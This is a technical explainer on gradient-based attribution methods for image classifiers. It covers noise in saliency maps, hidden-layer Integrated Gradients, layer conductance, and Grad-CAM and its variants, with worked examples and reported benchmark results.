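$$\text{SmoothGrad}(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \nabla S_c(x + \epsilon_n), \qquad \epsilon_n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

The noise level $\sigma$ has to be large enough to move some copies out of the region around $x$ where a ReLU network is linear. Otherwise, every copy has the same gradient and averaging changes nothing.

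A function that follows the line $2x$ with a tiny zigzag on top might have a slope of 12 on one interval of length 0.01, $-8$ on the next, and so on. Suppose we average its slope over noisy copies of $x$, where the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.0001$, almost every copy has the same slope as $x$ itself, either 12 or $-8$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the copies spread over dozens of intervals and the average settles near 2, but slowly, since the typical error is still about 1 with 100 copies.

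Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, tested the effect of the noise level on two trained ImageNet classifiers. Their method, SmoothTaylor, also averages over noisy copies $z = x + \epsilon$, but it multiplies each gradient by the distance from the copy back to the input:

$$\text{SmoothTaylor}_i(x) = \frac{1}{R} \sum_{r=1}^{R} \big(x_i - z_i^{(r)}\big) \frac{\partial S_c(z^{(r)})}{\partial x_i}.$$

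The scores below come from a version of the deletion test that replaces whole regions with random values, so lower scores are better. All rows use 100 copies.

| Noise level $\sigma$ | DenseNet121 | ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 23.45 | 23.00 |
| 0.01 | 23.90 | 23.46 |
| 0.1 | 22.03 | 21.44 |
| 0.3 | 21.24 | 20.83 |
| 0.5 | 21.25 | 21.00 |
| 1 | 21.88 | 22.16 |
| 2 | 23.54 | 24.48 |

IG with a black baseline scored 23.63 and 22.87, so SmoothTaylor with very weak noise was no real improvement. The best results came at intermediate noise levels, as one would expect if the gradients of trained networks still fluctuate from region to region. This evidence is indirect because Goh and colleagues measured the quality of the ranking, not the correlation between gradients. They also tuned the noise for each image, which lowered the scores to 19.55 and 19.30, but the tuning minimised the same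 score they report.

Averaging over Gaussian noise is the same as blurring the function, as *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola et al., 2026) shows for a related method. SmoothGrad's averaged map therefore estimates the gradient of a blurred classifier rather than the original one. The blurred classifier's score for an image is the average of the original classifier's scores on noisy copies of that image. If the network behaves differently on noisy images, the map partly describes that behaviour.

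SmoothTaylor explains the score at $x$ relative to the scores at nearby points, so it needs no fixed baseline. But for a linear function, the random differences $x_i - z_i$ average out to zero over enough noisy copies, and so does the attribution of every feature, however large its weight. The method can show how an input's score differs from the scores at nearby points, but not why the whole neighbourhood has a high score.

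### Pooling and strided convolutions

Some of the noise comes from particular layers. Image classifiers shrink their feature maps, often by max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block. In a two-by-two block, the position that held the largest value gets the entire gradient on the way back and the other three get zero, whereas average pooling would give each a quarter. Strided convolutions, whose filters move more than one position at a time, also spread the gradient unevenly. If a filter three positions wide moves two at a time, every second position feeds two outputs and the others feed only one.

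Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) traced this pattern through ResNet50 in *Saliency Strikes Back*, using a Fourier transform to split the gradient at each layer into coarse and fine patterns. They saw no strong artefacts in the last block. The share of fine patterns then jumped at each max-pooling step on the way to the input, and a checkerboard appeared. An untrained ResNet50 had a similar profile, so the pattern comes from the architecture rather than training. Replacing max-pooling with average pooling clearly reduced it. The results were similar for VGG16, where max-pooling added fewer fine patterns with a stride of 1 than with a stride of 2 or 4.

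The fine patterns also contributed little to the gradient's accuracy. Muzellec and colleagues used the gradient to predict the output for slightly altered images, and removing the gradient's high frequencies barely increased the error. Replacing the gradient with zeros, shuffled values or random noise increased the error much more.

The remedy, FORGrad, removes frequencies above a cut-off from the gradient before computing the attribution. The cut-off was chosen separately for each network and method using 1,280 ImageNet images, and then tested on other images. The scores below are insertion minus deletion, so higher is better. VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients over noisy copies instead of their mean.

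| Method | ResNet50 | ResNet50, filtered | Vision transformer | Vision transformer, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Gradient × input | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| IG | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

With filtering, SmoothGrad did better than Grad-CAM on ResNet50. Grad-CAM uses only the last convolutional layer and scored 0.31. So part of the advantage of attribution from a late layer may come simply from its coarse, smooth maps. RISE, which uses no gradients, did best with a score of 0.41, but it took 626 seconds for 100 images, compared with less than a second for the filtered raw gradient.

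The other evidence for FORGrad is weaker. Filtering hardly changed the results of another test, which checks whether the attributions of randomly chosen pixels match the drop in score when those pixels are removed. Muzellec and colleagues explain this by a bias in the test towards fine patterns. On ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, filtering lowered IG's score from 0.11 to 0.07. The small gains on the vision transformer fit their account of max-pooling as a source of noise, since the transformer has no max-pooling, but its gradients are noisy too.

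### The patch grid in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, turns each into a token, and mixes the tokens with attention. Its gradient maps often show the outlines of these patches as a grid. Wróbel and colleagues designed DAVE to remove this grid, along with a second source of noise in the attention layers.

They write each layer as an input-dependent matrix applied to its input, plus a constant: $F(X) = L(X)X + B$. In an attention layer, $L(X)$ contains the attention weights. By the product rule, the derivative has two parts:

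$$DF = L(X) + \big(DL(X)\big)X .$$

They call $L(X)$ the effective transformation, which is what the layer does to this input. The other term, the operator variation, is how the matrix would change if the input changed slightly.

The operator variation can be large even when the matrix is almost constant. In one dimension, let $f(x) = w(x)\,x$ with $w(x) = 2 + 0.01\sin(1000x)$. The factor $w$ stays within 0.01 of 2, but its slope reaches 10, so near $x = 1$ the derivative of $f$ swings between about $-8$ and 12. Averaging the derivative over many noisy copies of $x$ would recover the 2, and dropping the variation term gives it almost exactly in one pass.

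DAVE drops the term at every layer, which in code means treating quantities such as the attention weights as constants during the backward pass. The product of the effective transformation and the input then adds up to the output, apart from constant terms. For $f(x) = x \cdot x$ at $x = 3$, the effective transformation is 3 and the product is 9, which equals the output, whereas gradient × input gives 18. Because the attention weights are held constant, the attribution can't credit a patch for directing attention to another patch.

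To remove the grid, Wróbel and colleagues make 50 copies of the image, each rotated by up to 20 degrees, shifted by up to a tenth of its width or height, and sometimes flipped. They also add random noise to each copy, as SmoothGrad does. They compute the effective transformation for each copy, undo the rotation, shift and flip on the result, and average the results. Evidence attached to the object lines up again, while the grid, fixed to the frame, lands in a different place each time and blurs out. Finally, they multiply the average by the original image.

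One localisation test joins four images of different classes into a two-by-two grid and measures how much of the positive attribution for one class falls on its own image. A map spread evenly over the grid scores 25 per cent. On the standard ViT-B model, gradient × input scored 32.7 per cent, SmoothGrad 34.3, AttnLRP (a relevance propagation method) 58.4 and DAVE 60.2. On the newer DeiT-III, DAVE beat its best rival by much more, 65.8 per cent to 53.8. SmoothGrad barely improved on gradient × input on either model, so either random variation between nearby inputs is not the main problem in these models, or plain averaging does not solve it.

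On ViT-B, DAVE placed 78.6 per cent of its positive attribution inside the box around the object, behind another relevance propagation method at 80.8. When Wróbel and colleagues removed pixels from lowest-ranked to highest, DAVE preserved the class probability best. They show the effect of each of DAVE's three steps only in example images, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the gain comes from dropping the variation term and how much from averaging.

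### Irrelevant features that pass through the ReLUs

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) offer another explanation in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, arguing that networks don't filter out irrelevant features during the forward pass. A patch of background can produce positive weighted sums, which pass through the ReLUs and allow the gradient to pass back through them too.

As evidence, they replaced the top left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with the same 10 by 10 pixel patch of random values and trained a network on the result. The patch can't help distinguish the classes, and the network's accuracy hardly changed, yet the gradient in the patch was clearly nonzero.

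The conclusion that gradient maps can be untruthful is too strong. A nonzero gradient at the patch means that the score would change if the patch changed. The patch was always the same during training, so the network had no reason to become insensitive to it. The experiment does show that a network can be sensitive to a region without having learned anything from it.

In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues used hand-drawn outlines of the objects in 100 images to switch off hidden activations either on the object or in the background. Switching off the object's activations reduced the margin of the correct class much more. But the feature maps appeared to retain object and background features about equally often, which Kim and colleagues judged by eye and left for others to quantify.

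They also followed the gradient down through Inception V4, a deep ImageNet classifier. The gradient in the background was relatively small at the high layers and grew toward the input. Cutting off small values in the finished map is therefore too late, because some of the noise is already as large as the signal.

Their method, Rectified Gradient or RectGrad, applies a threshold at every layer instead. Let $a_i$ be a unit's activation and $R_i$ the gradient that has reached it. The backward pass lets the gradient through only if

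$$a_i R_i > \tau ,$$

and sets it to zero otherwise. The product $a_i R_i$ is gradient × activation, except that $R_i$ already reflects the thresholds above. The threshold $\tau$ is a percentile of these products within the layer, so it adapts to each layer's scale. At the input, the method multiplies by the pixel values and keeps only positive results.

Kim and colleagues use a small linear example to justify the product. Four units have activations 3, 2, 1 and 0 and weights 1, 10, −100 and 1000. The first unit has the largest activation and the fourth has the largest weight, but the second contributes most to the score, with $2 \times 10 = 20$.

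In the two-feature network from the first section, the products at the hidden layer are 3 and −2. With $\tau = 0$, RectGrad blocks the second unit, and the gradient at the input becomes $(2, -1)$ instead of $(0, -3)$. Multiplying by the input $(2, 1)$ and keeping the positive part gives 4 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. RectGrad removes the cancellation that hid $x_1$, but it also discards all the evidence against the class, and its total of 4 has no simple relation to the score of 1.

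Raising the percentile makes the maps sparser. In photographs of a butterfly, percentiles between 80 and 90 highlighted the insect along with flowers or grass, and percentiles above 95 left mainly the spots on its wings. Kim and colleagues used the 98th percentile for their comparisons.

On the patch network, RectGrad and DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference input, gave the patch far less attribution than the other methods did. Kim and colleagues then ran two tests on CIFAR-10 that retrain the network, so that it isn't judged on altered images unlike those it was trained on. Lower scores are better in both. The first test removes the highest-ranked pixels, trains a new network on what is left and measures how far accuracy falls. RectGrad scored 0.5385, against 0.5408 for gradient × input, 0.5562 for a random ranking and 0.5568 for the raw gradient. The second test removes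 the lowest-ranked pixels, so accuracy should stay high. RectGrad scored 0.3382, DeepLIFT 0.3928 and the raw gradient 0.4455, which was again slightly worse than random. RectGrad is thus much better at identifying pixels the task doesn't need, but hardly better than gradient × input at finding those it does.

### Do large gradients mark the features that matter?

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the raw gradient more directly. They ranked the pixels of each image by the size of their gradient and made two new datasets, one with only the top-ranked pixels and one with only the same number of bottom-ranked pixels. They then trained a new network on each and compared accuracies. If large gradients mark useful pixels, the network trained on the top-ranked pixels should be more accurate.

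The result depended on the dataset and the network. The top-ranked pixels did better for a small fully connected network on photographs of house numbers. On Fashion MNIST, which contains clothing images, the gradient ranking was mostly no better than a random one. For ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the bottom-ranked pixels did better whenever the datasets kept less than 40 per cent of the pixels. For networks that had undergone adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, the top-ranked pixels did better on all four datasets.

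Retraining shows which pixels a new network can learn from, which may differ from those the original network used. Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew which pixels determined the class. Each image has two blocks, stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other always contains the same kind of square with lines through it. Networks trained on these images reached 99.99 per cent accuracy, and blanking out the square left almost every prediction unchanged. Even so, the gradients of ordinarily trained networks highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

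Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradient marks places where the evidence appears in other images, an effect they call feature leakage. To check, they made a version of the dataset with the digit always at the top, and the gradients of ordinary networks then highlighted only the digit.

A simplified dataset shows how leakage can arise. Each input has ten numbers. One of the first five, chosen at random, is $+1$ or $-1$ and gives the class. The others are all zero. The sum $x_1 + \dots + x_5$ classifies every input correctly, and its derivative is 1 for all five numbers, wherever the signal is. A linear model can't do better, but a network with a hidden layer could in principle have a larger gradient at the signal. When Shah and colleagues trained one with 10,000 hidden units, it also weighted all five equally. They proved that, among infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer, some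 classifier with the largest possible margin does the same.

Noise that builds up with depth can't explain this result, because the network has only one hidden layer and no pooling. The gradient correctly marks five places where a change would affect the score, but four of them are zero in this input. Multiplying by the input fixes this by setting the attribution at those four places to zero. It may not work in BlockMNIST, because the square has bright pixels of its own. Multiplying by activations at a hidden layer could work better if its units respond to digits and stay near zero over the square. If Kim and colleagues are right that networks pass irrelevant features forward, many units won't be that selective.

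## Attributing the decision to one hidden layer

If the lower layers distort the gradient, the simplest remedy is to stop the backward pass at a hidden layer above them and score that layer's units instead of pixels, treating the rest of the network above as a function of those units.

### Integrated Gradients at a hidden layer

Cut the network at layer $l$. Let $h(x)$ be the activations of that layer and $G$ everything above it, so that $F(x) = G(h(x))$. Run the baseline input $x'$ through the lower layers as well, which gives a hidden baseline $h' = h(x')$. Now move in a straight line from $h'$ to $h$ and follow the score:

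$$s(\alpha) = G\big(h' + \alpha (h - h')\big), \qquad s(0) = F(x'), \quad s(1) = F(x).$$

As in the proof of completeness at the input, the fundamental theorem of calculus and the chain rule split the change in score, now into one term per hidden unit:

$$F(x) - F(x') = \int_0^1 s'(\alpha)\, d\alpha = \sum_j (h_j - h'_j) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial G\big(h' + \alpha(h - h')\big)}{\partial h_j}\, d\alpha .$$

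The $j$-th term of the sum is the hidden IG score of unit $j$. The scores add up to the change in output whichever layer we choose. The lower layers affect the scores only by determining the two end points $h$ and $h'$. The formula doesn't include the derivatives of these layers, so the noise they would add to the gradient doesn't affect the scores.

This requires every path from input to output to pass through the cut. Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, records the layer's activations for the input and the baseline, then reruns the network with activations interpolated between the two, by default at 50 points. The rest of the network still receives the actual input, so if a skip connection bypasses the layer, the run at $\alpha = 0$ doesn't reproduce $F(x')$, and Captum's completeness check shows an error that adding steps can't remove. In a ResNet, placing the cut just after the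 point where a skip connection rejoins the main path avoids this problem.

A baseline for a hidden layer is also harder to choose than an input baseline such as a black image. Captum uses the layer's activations for a baseline input, and other candidates are all zeros and the average activation over a dataset. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post by an AI safety group on attributing one hidden layer to another, points out that a layer's average activation often differs from what the layer computes from the average activation of the layer below. When they differ, attributions between successive layers don't add up consistently. The post leaves the choice of baseline open.

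### Layer conductance

The straight line through activation space can pass through hidden states that no input produces. Layer conductance avoids this by moving in a straight line through the input space and following the hidden units wherever they go. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, took the formula for IG at the input and kept only the part of the gradient that flows through one hidden unit:

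$$\text{Cond}_j = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\, \frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha ,$$

with both derivatives taken at $x' + \alpha(x - x')$. The formula seems to need the noisy derivatives of the lower layers, but Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that they drop out. The sum over $i$ of $(x_i - x'_i)\,\partial h_j / \partial x_i$ is just the rate at which $h_j$ changes as $\alpha$ grows, so

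$$\text{Cond}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\, \frac{d h_j}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha .$$

Conductance is therefore IG at the hidden layer along the curved path that the activations follow as the image brightens. An implementation multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activation since the previous step.

Consider a network in which the two versions disagree:

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x - 1), \qquad y = \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 1).$$

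As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the hidden state goes from $(0, 0)$ to $(2, 1)$ and the output from 0 to 2. On the actual path, the output stays at zero until $x = 1$, and after that $h_1$ and $h_2$ each rise by 1, so conductance gives 1 to each unit. Hidden IG uses the straight line between the two hidden states, which runs through the points $(2\alpha, \alpha)$. The output is positive for the last two thirds of this line, so hidden IG gives $2 \times 2/3 = 4/3$ to $h_1$ and $2/3$ to $h_2$. The attributions add up to 2 under both methods. Halfway along the line the hidden state is $(1, 0.5)$, which no $x$ can produce, because $h_2$ is zero when $h_1$ is 1.

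Conductance and hidden IG differ most for a unit that switches on partway along the path and off again before the end. Hidden IG gives the unit zero because its value is the same at both ends, but conductance can give it a large attribution. Apollo Research's post considers this a drawback of curved paths. It argues that if we rotate the layer's coordinates so that a single coordinate holds the whole activation, measured from the baseline, that coordinate should get all the credit. Among path methods, only the straight line meets this requirement. Conductance is suited to describing how the score built up as the image faded in, while hidden IG is suited to comparing two hidden states without regard to how the network got from one to the other.

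It is unclear from tests whether conductance, which integrates gradients, is enough of an improvement on gradient × activation to justify the extra computation. Dhamdhere and colleagues removed filters from an ImageNet classifier one at a time and compared the drop in the class score with each method's prediction. The correlation was 0.79 for conductance and 0.92 for gradient × activation. They attribute the higher correlation to the test itself, since removing one filter is nearly the same operation as taking a gradient. They also used each method to pick five filters per group of classes and trained a small classifier on them. Its accuracy was 68.9 per cent with conductance and 56.9 per cent with gradient × activation, although there were only about 20 test images per class.

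Shrikumar and colleagues removed many units at once from a digit classifier. Multiplying a single gradient by the change in activation predicted the effect as well as conductance did, with mean errors of 255.3 and 255.5 respectively in one layer. It took about 14 seconds, while conductance took 564. They used scores from before the softmax to avoid saturation, so the comparison doesn't test the case that conductance's integral is meant to handle.

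### Saturation at the hidden layer

The one-ReLU function from the second section, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, shows what the move to a hidden layer gains and what it doesn't. Let $h = \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, so that $f = 1 - h$. The baseline $x = 0$ gives $h = 1$, and the input $x = 2$ gives $h = 0$. The gradient at $h$ is $-1$ everywhere on the way, so hidden IG is

$$(0 - 1) \times (-1) = 1,$$

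the whole change in output. Gradient × activation is $-1 \times 0 = 0$, just as gradient × input was. The hidden unit affects the output by switching off, and a method that multiplies by the activation can't credit a unit whose activation is zero.

Here $f$ is linear in $h$, so multiplying the gradient by the change in activation would have been enough, without the integral. The choice of hidden baseline matters. If we had started from $h = 0$ instead of from the activation at the baseline input, even hidden IG would have given 0, because the unit's activation would not have changed.

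Dhamdhere and colleagues illustrate saturation above the hidden layer with a network that doubles its input, $y = 2x$, and then caps the result at 1, so $z = \min(y, 1)$. (Their paper prints a maximum, but the description only fits a minimum.) At $x = 1$, the hidden value $y$ is 2, so the gradient of $z$ with respect to $y$ is zero.

| Score of the hidden unit | Saturation below it: $f = 1 - h$ | Saturation above it: $z = \min(y, 1)$ |
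|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient × change from baseline | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden IG or conductance | 1 | 1 |
| True change in output | 1 | 1 |

Attributing the decision to a hidden layer doesn't fix saturation by itself. It helps only methods that measure the change from a sensible baseline, and where the layers above the chosen one saturate, those methods still need to accumulate gradients along a path from the baseline to the actual activation.

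### Grad-CAM, step by step

The most common hidden-layer methods for images use only one gradient and no baseline. They work on convolutional layers, whose activations still have a spatial layout. Each filter in such a layer produces a feature map, a small grid of activations. We write $A^k_{ij}$ for the activation of map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and $Z$ for the number of positions in the grid.

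Their ancestor, Class Activation Mapping (CAM), works for networks that average each feature map over all positions and feed the averages into a single linear layer. The score for class $c$ then splits exactly by position, apart from the constant term:

$$S^c = \sum_k w^c_k\, \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \Big( \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij} \Big) .$$

The bracket on the right is the map. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, extended the idea to networks without this structure by letting the gradient stand in for the weights:

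1. Compute the gradient of the class score, before the softmax, with respect to every activation of the last convolutional layer.
2. Average it over the positions of each feature map, which gives one weight per map: $\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}$.
3. Add up the feature maps with these weights and discard the negative values: $L^c = \text{ReLU}\big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\big)$.
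4. Enlarge the resulting grid, 14 by 14 for the classifier VGG-16, to the size of the image.

In a network built for CAM, the gradient is the same at every position of a map, so averaging it changes nothing and Grad-CAM reproduces CAM up to a constant factor. Selvaraju and colleagues tested the ReLU in the third step by drawing a box around the highlighted region and comparing it with the annotated object. Removing the ReLU raised the error from 59.7 to 75.0 per cent, because the map then also picked up regions that belonged to other classes. This test measures localisation, so it doesn't show whether the discarded evidence mattered to the model.

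### Why Grad-CAM fails at earlier layers

Grad-CAM gives every position in a feature map the same weight, and this causes trouble as soon as the gradient differs between positions. Suppose a layer has two positions, one on a cat and one on a dog, and two feature maps, and we want to explain the score for "cat":

| | On the cat | On the dog |
|---|---|---|
| Map 1, activation | 2 | 2 |
| Map 1, gradient | 3 | −1 |
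| Map 2, activation | 1 | 0 |
| Map 2, gradient | −4 | 2 |

Map 1 responds to something that both animals have, such as fur. Its gradient differs between the two, since fur on the left counts for "cat" and fur on the right counts against it. Averaging the gradients gives map 1 a weight of 1 and map 2 a weight of $-1$. The Grad-CAM value is then $2 - 1 = 1$ on the cat and $2 - 0 = 2$ on the dog, so the map for "cat" is brightest on the dog.

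Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *There and Back Again*, trace Grad-CAM's failure to this averaging. In the last convolutional layer, many feature maps already respond to one kind of object, so a single weight per map is enough. Earlier maps respond to cats and dogs alike, and once averaging has removed the gradient's differences between positions, neither the weight nor the map contains information about the class. They also trained a linear classifier on each layer's features and found that accuracy generally rose with depth, which supports the claim that earlier features are less specific.

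They also measured the damage with the pointing game on photographs from the PASCAL VOC dataset. At the last convolutional layer of ResNet50, Grad-CAM hit the object 90.3 per cent of the time. At most earlier layers, it did worse than always pointing at the centre of the image, which hits 69.6 per cent. Selvaraju and colleagues had seen the same decline in example images and attributed it to the smaller receptive fields of units in earlier layers. The two accounts are compatible, since a unit whose receptive field covers only a patch of fur can't identify the animal.

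Averaging the gradient over positions can mislead even where the feature maps are specific. If the layers above ignore some positions, the gradient there is zero, but those positions still get the map's average weight, so any activation there counts as evidence. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained a classifier that could not use the lower part of the image and found that most CAM-based methods still gave it positive scores.

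Averaging the gradients also has an advantage, since a mean over 196 positions is much steadier than the gradient at any one of them. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, notes that individual gradients can be noisy or close to zero, while the activations reliably keep the layout of the image. *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation* (2023) reports that one weight per map can still extract useful information from shallow layers after a noise-reduction step.

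### Weights for each position

The obvious alternative is to skip the averaging and multiply each activation by its own gradient. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) proposes this under the name HiResCAM. It is gradient × activation, added up over the feature maps:

$$L^c_{ij} = \text{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij} \Big).$$

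In the example, the cat gets $6 - 4 = 2$ and the dog gets $-2$, which the ReLU sets to zero. If a single fully connected layer follows, the score is a weighted sum of the activations and the gradients are its weights, so the products of activation and gradient are the exact contribution of each position. This is the basis of the paper's proof that HiResCAM shows the locations such a network uses. With more layers on top, the products are only a linear approximation and have the same saturation problem. They also depend on the gradient at single positions, which gets noisier with every layer between the chosen layer and the output.

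LayerCAM applies a ReLU to each gradient before multiplying:

$$L^c_{ij} = \text{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k \text{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big) A^k_{ij} \Big).$$

LayerCAM gives the cat 6 and the dog 0. It drops the $-4$ from map 2, which is evidence against "cat" at the cat's own position, so the map shows where there is any positive evidence, even if the network later cancels some or all of it. Cai argues that LayerCAM and several related methods confuse locating an object with explaining a decision. LayerCAM works much better than Grad-CAM at shallow layers, but its maps are also noisier there than at deeper layers.

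### Grad-CAM with an integral

RSI-Grad-CAM, the method from *Baseline Computation for Attribution Methods Based on Interpolated Inputs*, keeps Grad-CAM's one weight per map and changes how to compute it. The image fades in from a baseline, and the weight of map $k$ is the average over positions of

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y^c(\alpha)}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, dA^k_{ij}(\alpha) ,$$

which is the layer conductance of that unit. The rest follows Grad-CAM: multiply each feature map by its weight, add them up, discard negative values and enlarge.

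This fixes the saturation problem in the weights, since a map whose gradient has vanished at the full image can still get a weight from gradients earlier in the path. The method still averages, so in principle the cat-and-dog problem remains. It also counts the activation twice, because conductance is already a contribution to the score and the method multiplies it by the activation again. If we double one feature map and halve the weights applied to it, the network computes the same function. Conductance and Grad-CAM don't change, but that map's contribution to the RSI-Grad-CAM heat map doubles. The final scores have no fixed relation to the change in output.

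The path again requires a baseline input. A black image is not neutral for the classifier VGG19, which gave "matchstick" a probability of 0.076 and "nematode" 0.057, whereas a uniform output over its 1,000 classes would give each 0.001. Using a slightly altered black image, trained to make the output nearly uniform, hardly changed the heat maps for the one photograph in the paper, but one photograph is too little evidence to say that the choice of baseline doesn't matter.

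### Starting late and working down

All these methods must use either a late layer, which has a coarse grid, or an early layer, which has a fine grid but poor weights. *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations* (Qiu, Jin and Zhang, 2023) presents FG-CAM, which combines the late layer's weights with an earlier layer's grid.

It starts at the last convolutional layer with the weights of Grad-CAM or a similar method and multiplies each feature map by its weight, without adding the maps up. Every unit of the layer then has an importance $I_j = w_k A^k_j$, where $k$ is its map. The next step passes this importance down one layer at a time. Each upper unit $j$ divides its importance among the lower units $i$ in proportion to how much they excited it:

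$$I_i = \sum_j \frac{w^+_{ij}\, a_i}{\sum_{i'} w^+_{i'j}\, a_{i'}}\; I_j ,$$

where $a_i$ is the lower unit's activation and $w^+_{ij}$ is the connecting weight, or zero if that weight is negative. If an upper unit has an importance of 6 and its three inputs have activations 1, 1 and 2 with weights 2, 1 and $-1$, they receive 4, 2 and 0. At the target layer, the method adds up the feature maps and discards negative values. With a modified rule for the last step, it can go all the way down to the pixels.

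Qiu and colleagues compared the methods on VGG-16 with 2,000 ImageNet images. Each score is the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better. The grids come from three successively earlier pooling layers.

| Method | 14 × 14 grid | 28 × 28 grid | 56 × 56 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.285 | 0.109 | 0.064 |
| LayerCAM | 0.466 | 0.448 | 0.429 |
| FG-CAM with Grad-CAM weights | 0.506 | 0.498 | 0.494 |

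Grad-CAM collapses, LayerCAM declines slowly and FG-CAM barely changes. FG-CAM is steady partly because it uses the class only at the last convolutional layer, and below that it divides importance using only weights and activations. The earlier layers therefore refine where the last layer's evidence came from, without adding new evidence about the class. The result also comes from a single, fairly old network.

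FG-CAM replaces the gradient with a rule for passing attribution down to lower layers, and this rule ignores inhibition. The input with the negative weight received no attribution, although changing it would change the upper unit. FG-CAM therefore combines hidden-layer attribution with modified backward rules.

### From hidden positions back to pixels

Most of the other methods don't use the lower layers when they turn hidden scores into a heat map. They enlarge the grid by bilinear interpolation, which sets each pixel to a weighted average of the four nearest cells. A 7 by 7 grid has only 49 numbers for the 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, and interpolation adds no information. One bright cell becomes a soft blob 64 pixels wide, so the map can't show an object's outline or separate two small objects side by side, even if the network used those details.

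*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) adds that the interpolation introduces its own artefacts. In its example, a dermatologist who has to judge whether a mole's border is irregular learns little from a blob over the mole. Maps from shallower layers, at 56 by 56, are sharper but noisier and less specific to the class, which is a reason to combine layers.

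Chen, Li and colleagues, in *Diffusion Models for Attribution* (AAAI 2025), treat the step from hidden scores to pixels as a separate source of information loss. This loss happens after the attribution, so it would remain even if every hidden score were exactly right. They therefore work on the pixels directly. For each image, they train a network to add as much noise as it can to every pixel while the classifier keeps its prediction, and pixels that tolerate little noise count as important. They report that the classifier needs less than 3 per cent of the pixel values to regain its confidence, against at least 13 per cent for other methods. The test rebuilds an image out of noise, which is close to what the method optimises, so the gap overstates the method's advantage. The few pixels that trigger the prediction amid noise may also differ from those the classifier relied on in the clean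 photograph.

Enlarging the map also treats each hidden position as if it depended only on the pixels underneath it. The region of the image that can affect a unit, called its receptive field, is usually much larger. It starts at one pixel and grows at every layer by the filter width minus one, times the spacing of that layer's inputs in pixels. For VGG-16, with its 3 by 3 filters and four pooling steps, the receptive field is 196 by 196 pixels at the last convolutional layer. Each cell of the 14 by 14 map covers only 16 by 16 pixels of the enlarged picture, so the area that can affect a central unit is about 150 times the area its cell covers. Pixels near the middle of the field usually matter most, because many more paths connect them to the unit, but the map cannot show when the evidence came from further out.

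Some methods show image patches instead of a heat map and face the same difficulty. Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, attribute the class score to a hidden layer, extract six typical activation patterns from the units that support the class, and cut out the image patch that best matches each one. In ResNet50, a patch is 32 by 32 pixels at an earlier layer and 74 by 74 at the last convolutional layer, although the receptive fields of units in the middle of either layer cover the whole image. To check whether the patches contain what the units responded to, they combined the six into one picture and ran the classifier on it. The classifier predicted the right class for 94.1 per cent of classes with patches from the later layer and 56.3 per cent with patches from the earlier one. When they took patches only from images that the classifier had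 assigned to other classes, the figures fell to 71.0 and 30.0 per cent. The later layer's patches have more than five times the area, so the test can't separate the effect of the layer from the effect of patch size.

### The layers below the cut

A hidden-layer map explains how the upper layers turned activations into a score, but not how the lower layers turned pixels into activations. If two networks share their upper layers and produce the same activations for an image, their hidden-layer maps are identical, even if one network's activations came from the animal and the other's from the grass.

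Conductance offers an exact way to fill this gap, because its formula is a sum over input features. Leaving out the sum gives the share of hidden unit $j$ that is due to feature $i$. For the two-feature network from the first section, with input $(2, 1)$ and baseline $(0, 0)$, the shares are:

| | Through $h_1$ | Through $h_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | $4$ | $-4/3$ | $8/3$ |
| $x_2$ | $-1$ | $-2/3$ | $-5/3$ |
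| Total | $3$ | $-2$ | $1$ |

The column totals are the hidden-layer scores and the row totals are the IG scores at the input. The individual cells show that $x_1$ supports the class through one unit and counts against it through the other, which neither set of totals shows. Dhamdhere and colleagues used this split to draw a separate pixel map for each important filter. They found, for instance, an early filter that picked out glare in photographs with different labels.

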